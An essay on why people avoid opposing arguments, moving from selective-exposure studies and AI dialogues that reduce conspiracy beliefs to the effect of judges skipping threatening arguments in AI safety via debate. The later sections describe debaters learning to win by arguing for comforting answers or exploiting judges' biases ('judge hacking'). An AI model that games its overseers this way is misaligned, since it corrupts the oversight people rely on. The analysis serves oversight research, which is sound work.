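Frimer and colleagues compared Canadian party supporters with undecided voters to separate a liking for agreement from a dislike of disagreement. Supporters of the Conservatives and of the left-wing New Democrats were both more interested than undecided voters in hearing from their own side. The New Democrats were also less interested than undecided voters in hearing from the other side, which is evidence of avoidance. The Conservatives were not significantly less interested, but the study included only 28 of them and could easily have missed a modest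 difference.

### Expecting to feel worse than one does

Frimer and colleagues asked 236 people why they would or wouldn't listen to someone's views on same-sex marriage. Two expectations helped explain their answers. People thought that hearing an opponent would be unpleasant, because it would make them angry or take a lot of effort, and that it could cause a fight or damage their relationship with the speaker. The second expectation predicted reluctance only among opponents of same-sex marriage. The two sets of answers overlapped so much, though, that the researchers advise caution in treating them as separate motives.

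People's expectations of how bad it will feel to hear opposing views are partly wrong. *Selective Exposure Partly Relies on Faulty Affective Forecasts* (Dorison, Minson and Rogers, 2019) compared how bad people expected to feel with how bad they felt, in studies with 2,455 participants in total. Hillary Clinton's voters overestimated how unpleasant it would be to watch Trump's inaugural address or to read statements by his voters. Democrats and Republicans made the same mistake about speeches by the other party's senators.

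People expected listening to their opponents to be more unpleasant than it was because they underestimated how much they would agree with them. When Dorison and colleagues corrected these forecasts, selective exposure fell by 24 to 34%, so mistaken forecasts explain only part of it.

A similar correction might help some patients, since many people who take a Huntington's test cope better than clinicians once feared. But the error can't have the same cause. A reader may find that she agrees with half of an opponent's speech, but agreement plays no part in how a woman reacts to learning that she has 42 CAG repeats. People who refuse the test may also know themselves better than people who refuse a speech, because a bad result would stay with them for decades.

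Researchers disagree about why people find opposing views unpleasant. Minson and Dorison review three explanations. One is Festinger's, that the views threaten a person's sense of self, and another is that thinking about them takes effort. The third is naïve realism, the illusion that one sees the world objectively. People under this illusion assume that anyone who disagrees with them must be ignorant or biased, so they find listening frustrating. Minson and Dorison think the existing evidence is strongest for naïve realism. If they are right, many people who skip an opposing argument are confident that it is worthless, unlike a patient who skips a test because she expects it to be right.

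What others will think can also affect which arguments people choose to hear. In Hart and colleagues' data, people who answered anonymously showed a stronger preference for agreement (0.45) than those who did not (0.32), perhaps because people like to appear open-minded. Moore, Dorison and Minson, in *The contingent reputational benefits of selective exposure*, found that choosing what to read with an audience in mind can help a person's reputation, but only under certain conditions. Observers judge the choice by the kind of interaction they expect to have with the person, and people don't anticipate this when choosing.

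### Behaviour outside the laboratory

What people read in daily life depends heavily on what is around them. During the 1940 presidential campaign, the Republican Party spent more than twice as much as the Democrats, so there was more pro-Republican material to read. Researchers found that Republicans read mostly pro-Republican material, which looked like avoidance. Frimer and colleagues recount that later researchers who allowed for the difference in available material concluded that the Democrats had been the more selective side.

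Evidence from online behavior suggests weaker avoidance than the laboratory studies do. In a study of online news with 727 participants, people were more likely to open a story if it supported their opinion, but only marginally less likely to open one that challenged it. They did not abandon a story when they met something they disagreed with. On Facebook, both liberals and conservatives click on posts from the other side, conservatives somewhat more often.

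The news study separates the decision to start reading from the decision to continue, which laboratory experiments tend to combine. Any reluctance seems to affect the first. A patient faces a similar decision about whether to open the letter, but she learns everything from its first line. A reader who opens an article can stop halfway, or read on and find it unconvincing.

### When an AI makes the argument

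Most people now have access to a system that can argue against almost any belief they hold. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested how well such a system persuades. Its participants were 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory, for example that fraud had decided the 2020 presidential election. Each person described the theory, gave the evidence for it and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100.

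The researchers then randomly assigned people to two kinds of conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, one of the strongest language models of its time. For 60% of participants, they instructed the model to argue against the theory, starting from the person's own evidence. The others talked to it about a neutral subject, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI. The conversations had three rounds and lasted 8.4 minutes on average.

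In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more among people whose theory the AI had disputed than among the others, and in the second the difference was 12.3 points. The effect was virtually unchanged two months after the first experiment. A professional fact-checker rated 128 of the AI's claims and found 127 true and one misleading.

The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that believers can't bear to hear contrary evidence, because many of them read several hundred words of it and changed their minds. But Costello and colleagues measured how people responded to the argument and did not ask whether they wanted to hear it.

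### Who could refuse, and when they left

The participants were members of an online panel who take surveys for money. They had agreed to a survey and did not learn that they would talk to an AI until after they had described their beliefs. They could leave at any time, but leaving probably meant losing their payment. The researchers' figures show when people dropped out.

| When people left | First experiment | Second experiment |
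|---|---|---|
| After passing the entry checks, before the conversation | 7.8% | 10.1% |
| Later in the session | 1.8% | 3.7% |

The people who left before the conversation had not seen any of the AI's arguments. Some may have disliked writing about their beliefs or the prospect of talking to a machine, but others could have been bored or interrupted. Even if all of them were avoiding a challenge to their views, they would be a small minority.

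Dropout later in the session is better evidence, because by then researchers had assigned people to an argument or to neutral conversation. The two groups dropped out at similar rates. About 14 people left the first experiment, too few for a useful comparison. Nearly 60 left the second, enough to rule out a very large difference between the groups but not a moderate one. But so few people left overall that the argument can't have driven away more than a few per cent.

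People who heard the argument were also about as likely as the others to return for the follow-up surveys. Ten days after the first experiment, 15.7% of them did not return, compared with 15.6% of the others. After two months the figures were 32.1% and 31.1%. If hearing the argument had been miserable, the people who heard it should have dropped out at a clearly higher rate.

Some participants who stayed in the session probably skimmed the AI's replies and typed a few words in return, which is a form of cognitive avoidance. But the average fall in belief would be hard to explain if most people had done this.

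It is less clear whether the argument threatened people personally. The belief that a secret group controls the government may be important to someone's view of the world, but learning that it is false is not bad news about their health. Costello and colleagues found that the AI had less effect on participants who rated their theory as most important to them, lowering their belief by only 5.8 points (uncertainty range 0.3 to 11.4). These participants had the most to lose, and they may have resisted the argument, read it less carefully or had better answers to it.

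The people in these experiments may also have been easier to reach than other believers. Costello and colleagues doubt that many entrenched believers would choose to talk to a chatbot that disputes their views. They suggest ways to encourage these believers, including payment and anonymity, but did not test any. They also did not study people who belong to conspiracy groups or attend their events.

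In the second experiment, people whose theory the AI had disputed became more willing to ignore or unfollow social media accounts that promoted it. This side effect resembles the problem the researchers were trying to solve, because people who had changed their minds now planned to avoid the side they used to be on. That may be sensible if the accounts spread falsehoods, but a researcher who looked only at what these people read would call it selective exposure.

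### Later AI experiments

Costello's team and others have since extended the method. *Just the facts*, a follow-up with 1,297 participants, compared eight versions of the conversation and found that the effect persisted in most of them. The versions differed in what happened during the conversation, so comparing them can't show who would have agreed to have one.

Other work has tested beliefs closer to people's loyalties. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, in *Dialogues on Democracy*, used AI conversations to reduce false beliefs about election fraud, and Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, did the same for conspiracy theories about Jews. A voter may take a challenge to such a belief as an attack on his side. But these beliefs are about other people, and giving one up doesn't mean expecting to become ill.

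Hopkins and colleagues also compared dropout rates between the groups in their studies. This check is necessary because if the angriest believers leave the group that hears the argument, that group will look more persuadable than it was. But the comparison covers only people who enrolled, so it misses anyone who saw the invitation and closed the page.

It is unclear whether people are more or less willing to hear an opposing argument from an AI than from a person. Some reasons for avoiding a human opponent, such as the risk of ruining a friendship or losing face, don't apply to a chatbot. However, Costello and colleagues cite earlier research in which people were less receptive to corrections and advice labelled as coming from AI, and in their own experiments the AI was less persuasive to people who distrusted AI. *Human-AI dialogue research*, Rand, Pennycook and Costello's list of their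 team's studies, includes one in which conversations with an AI lowered conspiracy beliefs even when participants thought it was human. This suggests that the AI label isn't necessary for persuasion, but it doesn't show how the label affects the decision to listen.

People may avoid an AI's argument more because of its length than because it is labeled as AI. GPT-4 Turbo often replied with hundreds of words, and people who feel overloaded with medical information tend to avoid it. A person might leave a long reply unread even if she would happily have read a paragraph.

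### How an argument differs from a test result

A Huntington's test result is about the person who receives it, who can't unlearn it and has almost no way to dispute it. Most arguments are less personal and easier to dispute or forget. A reader can object to the evidence, look for a reply or dismiss the writer, and go on believing what she believed before.

The model of optimal expectations gives a rough idea of how much this matters. In it, a test is worth p(Ω − δ) − C to someone living by a comforting belief, where p is her chance of being wrong, Ω the loss from acting on the mistake, δ the comfort and C the trouble of finding out. Now replace the test with an argument, and suppose that if she is wrong, she still has a chance r of dismissing it. She then keeps her comfort and her mistake, so the value becomes

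(1 − r) · p(Ω − δ) − C

Suppose p and δ are both 0.5. For many political and historical beliefs, Ω is close to zero, because being wrong about who killed President Kennedy has no practical consequences for an ordinary person. If she could not dismiss the argument at all, hearing it would reduce her expected comfort by 0.25. If she has a 90% chance of dismissing it, the expected loss is only 0.025. If the effort of reading, C, is 0.06, as in the earlier examples, it now matters more than the dread.

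People who skip arguments should then mostly be avoiding a chore, and small rewards or shorter texts should persuade them to engage. This fits the finding that people rate hearing from opponents about the same as taking out the rubbish. It also fits that people who are unsure of their views avoid arguments more, since they are less likely to dismiss the argument. However, the calculation assumes that dismissing an argument has no downside, whereas some people expect to get angry.

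Another difference is that a test may bring good news, as it does for about half of the people at risk of Huntington's. Someone who starts to read the case against her view already knows that it will argue against her, but not how strong it will be. If it is weaker than she expected, she should become surer of her view. A fair-minded reader therefore can't expect, on average, to lose confidence by reading an opposing argument. If she does expect to, she already suspects that she is wrong, and is more like a patient who has noticed symptoms.

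Neither difference is absolute. Some people dismiss even a test result, as many people with HIV in Malawi seem to have done. An argument can also be hard to dismiss, since the effect of the AI conversations lasted at least two months. A reader who can't answer an argument may be unable to regain her old certainty, even if she never admits it.

Some arguments are also much closer to a diagnosis than others. If an AI explains to a smoker why his cough may be lung cancer, he can't dismiss the argument as politics. He may still tell himself that the AI is wrong, which is easier than disputing a scan. He might refuse to listen both out of dread, as people do when they avoid medical tests, and out of distrust, as they do with political opponents.

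The conspiracy experiments provide no direct evidence of how often people would refuse a message like this, or any other argument from an AI, if they were free to choose. The nearest evidence on health predictions comes from Hua's online risk calculators, which compute a personal forecast but are not AI systems in the modern sense. About one in ten of her volunteers declined to see their forecast. A larger share would probably decline if an AI raised the subject unasked, because those people would not have volunteered.

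## What would refusing to read do to AI debate, and how could it be tested?

AI debate is a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes it as a game in which two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Developers would train the systems on these verdicts, rewarding the winner as much as they penalize the loser.

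The judge does not need to know the answer. The proposal's central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a system that lies should usually lose to an opponent that exposes the lie, and both should learn to be honest. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a particular setting.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes only two weeks. A judge who stops reading after Alice's reply picks Alaska and misses the answer that would have changed the choice to Bali. Debates can be short because they follow a single line of argument, but this also means that one unread statement can reverse the verdict.

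*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) explicitly assumes that the judge reads the debate, describing a user who "reads the conversation transcript" before naming a winner. Irving and colleagues worried that judges might believe whatever they want to hear, but they meant belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion. Belief bias affects how a judge weighs an argument she has read, so it doesn't cover a judge who skips the argument.

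### Experiments with human judges

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer while the judge asks it questions. The AI argues for the wrong answer half the time.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) found that debates between humans helped judges answer hard questions about a text they had not read. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested the same idea with AI debaters and science-fiction stories. Their human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% with no help. But few people would care which answer about a science-fiction story is correct.

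Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied a more contested subject, COVID-19. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who thought the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. These judges said whether specific claims were true, both before and after hearing from AI systems that could cite sources. Debate raised their accuracy from 63% to 70%, while consultancy left it at about 60%. The researchers also tested climate claims, but only with AI models as judges.

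In the newest experiment, Carro, Mester and colleagues (*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, October 2026) asked human judges about ten areas of science and technology, such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. They first recorded whether each judge held the right general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft exist. Accuracy on the specific question rose from 41% to 58% among the 92 judges who read a debate about it, and fell from 51% to 49% among the 80 who had a consultancy.

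| Judges | Debate: before → after | Consultancy: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, mainstream views | 64% → 71% | 63% → 56% |
| COVID-19, sceptical views | 62% → 69% | 59% → 64% |
| Technology, right general belief | 62% → 70% | 60% → 58% |
| Technology, wrong general belief | 20% → 44% | 38% → 34% |

Judges with a wrong belief about the technology gained the most from debate, but they were still wrong more often than right afterwards. There were only 45 of them, and their gain was not statistically significant on its own.

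The table can't show how judges respond to a threat. Carro and colleagues deliberately chose subjects on which people have weak beliefs, including exoplanets, which hardly anyone finds threatening. The COVID-19 claims come closer to being a threat, but many were neutral, such as one about whether men often have more antibodies than women after exposure. Sceptics and mainstream judges also started with almost the same accuracy, so their general views probably gave them little reason to prefer one answer on most claims.

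### Did the judges read both sides?

Rahman and colleagues required judges to write at least 50 characters after each round and to explain their final decision. A task took about 11 minutes on average, including the writing. The writing requirement makes it hard to ignore a debate altogether, but a judge could still skim one side and comment on the other.

The researchers removed incomplete and abnormally short sessions. They held the consultancies first, then picked 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully. These methods are sensible for finding careful judges, but they exclude the people most likely to skip the reading. They also make the comparison with consultancy less fair, because the debate judges were more engaged and had more practice.

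Khan and colleagues limited each transcript to 900 words, which takes about four minutes to read. Their annotators spent over a thousand hours on 6,476 judgements, an average of at least nine minutes each, so the average judge had time to read everything. Some judges could still have skipped a side. The researchers had also already cut their 30 judges to 21, based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their answers.

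Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people and kept 507. They excluded those who finished very quickly or failed an attention check, and removed others at random to balance the groups. The check asked about an uncontroversial aspect of the subject, so someone who had read only one side could probably pass it.

Judges seem to take in opposing arguments when they have to respond to them. In Rahman and colleagues' consultancies, the AI argued against the judge's first answer in 223 sessions, and the judge switched to the AI's answer in about 60% of them. If anything, judges gave way too easily, since about half of those who were right at first switched to the AI's wrong answer.

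### What skipping would do to accuracy

To illustrate the effect of skipping with invented numbers, suppose that judges who read both sides are right 80% of the time, and that 30% of judges skip the side whose conclusion threatens them and pick the comforting answer.

When the truth is threatening, only the 70% who read both sides can be right, and 80% of them are, so accuracy is 56%. When the truth is comforting, the other 30% are also right, by luck, so accuracy is 86%.

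| Share who skip | Accuracy when the truth threatens | Accuracy when it comforts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 10% | 72% | 82% | 77% |
| 30% | 56% | 86% | 71% |
| 37.5% | 50% | 87.5% | 69% |
| 50% | 40% | 90% | 65% |

A laboratory that saw only the 71% average would think its judges were somewhat worse than hoped and would miss the 30-point gap. If only one question in five concerned the judges personally, the average would be 78% and the problem would be very hard to notice.

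Once more than 37.5% of judges skip, they do worse than chance on threatening truths. In general, if a is the accuracy of judges who read both sides, the limit is

1 − 1/(2a)

The limit on skipping is 43% for judges who are right 88% of the time, as in Khan and colleagues' debates, and 29% for judges who are right 70% of the time, as with the COVID-19 claims.

The example is probably too harsh in assuming that everyone who skips picks the comforting answer. A judge who reads only the side she likes is much like a judge in a consultancy with an AI that agrees with her. In Rahman and colleagues' study, judges who started out wrong ended up right in 19% of such consultancies, compared with about 45% of debates. Judges who started out right stayed right in 90% of such consultancies. If skippers did as well as these judges, accuracy in the example would be 62% on threatening truths and 83% on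 comforting ones.

### What the debaters would learn

A system trained on these verdicts learns to argue in whatever way wins. With 30% skipping, a debater who defends a threatening truth wins 56% of the time and its opponent wins 44%. Honesty still wins more often, but its lead falls from 60 percentage points to 12. Developers would need nearly 40 times as many verdicts to be equally sure that honesty was winning, so training would be slower and more easily skewed by chance.

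Above 37.5%, the comforting answer wins more often. In the game that Irving and colleagues describe, the systems choose which answers to defend, so both would learn to give the comforting one. Even a judge who read every word would then see no argument for the true answer.

The systems would have to recognise which conclusions people don't want to read, but this may not be difficult. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) assumes that debaters predict what a human rater would say from their prior knowledge of human judgement and what they learn in training.

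Even if few judges skip arguments, debaters could learn subtler habits. An honest debater might soften an unwelcome conclusion or leave it until the end. This tact is useful unless it makes the judge miss the point. A dishonest debater might warn the judge that the other side's case is upsetting. Carro and colleagues call it "judge hacking" when AI systems exploit their judges' biases.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) gives a more hopeful result, but its questions were about stories, so judges had no reason to avoid reading either side's arguments.

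The judges' bias could also spread to models trained on their verdicts. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the judges' verdicts and letting it decide most debates. A model trained on verdicts from judges who skip parts of the debate would tend to favour comforting answers, even though it processes both sides in full. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses the judge's verdict directly as a label for rewarding a stronger model, so any bias in the verdict would pass into that model's training.

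### Threat, overload and distrust

Judges may also skip arguments because there is too much to read or because they don't trust an AI. These causes have different remedies, so it matters which one applies.

| Cause | When judges skip more | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | The conclusion is bad news for them | Judges without a stake |
| Overload | The arguments are long | Shorter arguments |
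| Distrust | They know that an AI wrote the arguments | Evidence they can check themselves |

Average accuracy doesn't show whether people skip reading because of threat or overload. Suppose the 30% who skip are tired and guess, so they are right half the time. Overall accuracy is then the same 71% as before, but it no longer differs between threatening and comforting truths.

It is harder to tell whether a judge distrusts AI or feels threatened by the answer. A judge who dismisses anything an AI writes will fall back on what she already believed, which is often the comforting answer. Her verdicts could look like those of a frightened judge. To separate the two, researchers would have to change who she thinks wrote the arguments.

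### A test

An experiment could separate these causes by randomly choosing who has something to fear. Like the experiments on avoiding medical results, it could use a fictional disease. Volunteers would take a harmless saliva test for an invented enzyme deficiency and receive a positive or negative result at random. They would then judge a debate about whether the deficiency damages the heart.

Because the disease is invented, the researchers would have to supply the true answer. They could write two versions of a medical report, one concluding that the deficiency is harmful and the other that it is harmless, and give one version to the debaters but not to the judge. The debaters would quote from it, much as Khan and colleagues' debaters quoted from stories the judges could not see.

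| | Report says harmful | Report says harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Judge told she has the deficiency | Truth threatens | Truth comforts |
| Judge told she does not have it | Truth is neutral | Truth is neutral |

Judges would open each argument with a separate button, labelled with the answer the argument supports. They could skip any argument and still receive full pay, plus a bonus for a correct verdict. People without the deficiency would skip some arguments out of boredom. If people with the deficiency skipped the case for harm more often than people without it, but skipped the case for harmlessness no more often, the difference would be due to feeling threatened.

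The researchers could also offer some judges a small bonus to open an argument. A judge who turns down the money is less likely to be just saving time. They could measure overload by randomly varying the length of the arguments, say 100 or 300 words, and distrust by randomly varying whether the label mentions an AI.

A 100-word argument takes about 25 seconds to read, so a judge who had it open for three seconds did not read it. A judge who had it open for two minutes may not have read it either, because she could have been doing something else. After the verdict, each judge should therefore answer a question about each side's argument that someone who had read only the other side could not answer.

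About a week beforehand, the judges would fill in an avoidance scale. Its questions should be about results for this kind of illness, since questions about health in general have predicted refusals poorly. If high scorers skip more of the reading when the conclusion threatens them, but not otherwise, they are probably avoiding the news rather than the effort of reading.

The analysis must include everyone assigned to a group, even those who quit or rushed, because the usual practice of removing fast sessions would remove evidence of the behaviour the experiment is meant to measure. With about 200 judges in each group, researchers would have a good chance of detecting a rise in skipping from 10% to 20%.

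The main difficulty is ethical, because volunteers would briefly believe something false and worrying about their health. A review board might refuse to allow this, even if the researchers told the volunteers the truth straight afterwards. A gentler version would give some judges a ticket that becomes worthless if the deficiency is harmful according to the report. But losing five dollars is a much milder threat than heart disease, so this would probably understate how often people avoid medical arguments.

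### Getting judges to read

Developers could withhold the verdict button until a judge has opened both sides' arguments and answered a question about each. This would catch judges who skip the reading out of laziness. It might not help those who feel threatened, because some could get through the page while paying little attention and others would quit.

For training, though, a judge who quits does less harm than one who gives a verdict after reading only half the debate, so developers could let judges pass on any question without losing pay. In the example above, if the 30% who skip chose to pass instead, the remaining verdicts would be right 80% of the time, whether the truth was threatening or comforting. Developers should still record who passes and on which questions, since the remaining judges may differ in other ways from those who pass.

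Shortening arguments further to reduce overload might leave even less room for good evidence. Experimenters already keep them short: Carro and colleagues allowed 100 words per turn, and Khan and colleagues allowed 150. Khan and colleagues found that the most common reason for a wrong verdict in a debate was a weak argument from the debater who was right, usually because it chose poor quotations.

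Quotations can also help a judge who distrusts the AI. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, software checked each quotation against the story and marked the ones that matched, and judges knew to trust only those. The judge can still rely on the marked quotations, though she can't tell what the AI left out.

The most direct way to deal with threatening conclusions is to use judges who have no stake in them. For example, someone with no family history of Huntington's disease could judge a debate about how early its symptoms begin. Such judges are harder to find when a conclusion would upset almost everyone, or when the stake is a political loyalty that judges don't mention.

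Irving and colleagues suggest using a majority vote of several judges. When Carro and colleagues grouped their judges' answers into threes, the majority was right 63% of the time after a debate, up from 43% before. But voting strengthens whichever tendency the judges share. A majority of three independent judges has a 59% chance of being right about a threatening truth if each judge has a 56% chance, but only a 41% chance if skipping has reduced each judge's chance to 44%.

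An AI judge would process every argument, but Carro and colleagues found that debate did not reliably help AI judges. Reading the debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but seemed to lower Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, although that drop could be due to chance.

Asking judges to reflect on their values first is easy, and the same exercise has made volunteers more willing to see a medical risk score. It may have less effect in AI debate, because an argument is easier to dismiss than a score. The proposed experiment could include it as another randomised condition.

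### Would paid judges simply read?

Refusal to read may be less of a problem in AI debate because judges would be paid to read. Few of the paid participants in the conspiracy experiments left when an AI argued against their beliefs. Laboratories can also train judges and drop careless ones, and most questions would not affect a judge personally.

But paying people per debate rewards them for finishing, whether or not they read the arguments. Debate is meant for questions that judges can't check, so an employer can't just pay for correct verdicts. The employer could mix in questions with known answers, but would learn little about avoidance unless some of those answers were threatening to the judge. A woman who carefully reads a debate about exoplanets may still skip the argument that a supplement she takes every day damages the liver.

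The objection is weakest when nobody pays the judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that once an AI system is in use, its supervisor is often deciding whether to accept a single model's answer, as in the setup called consultancy. The paper's guarantees depend on a limit on how often that person carries out a check wrongly. A patient who asks an AI about her own symptoms may skip a check because she fears the result. If researchers estimate the limit from people checking answers that don't affect them, it will be too low for her.
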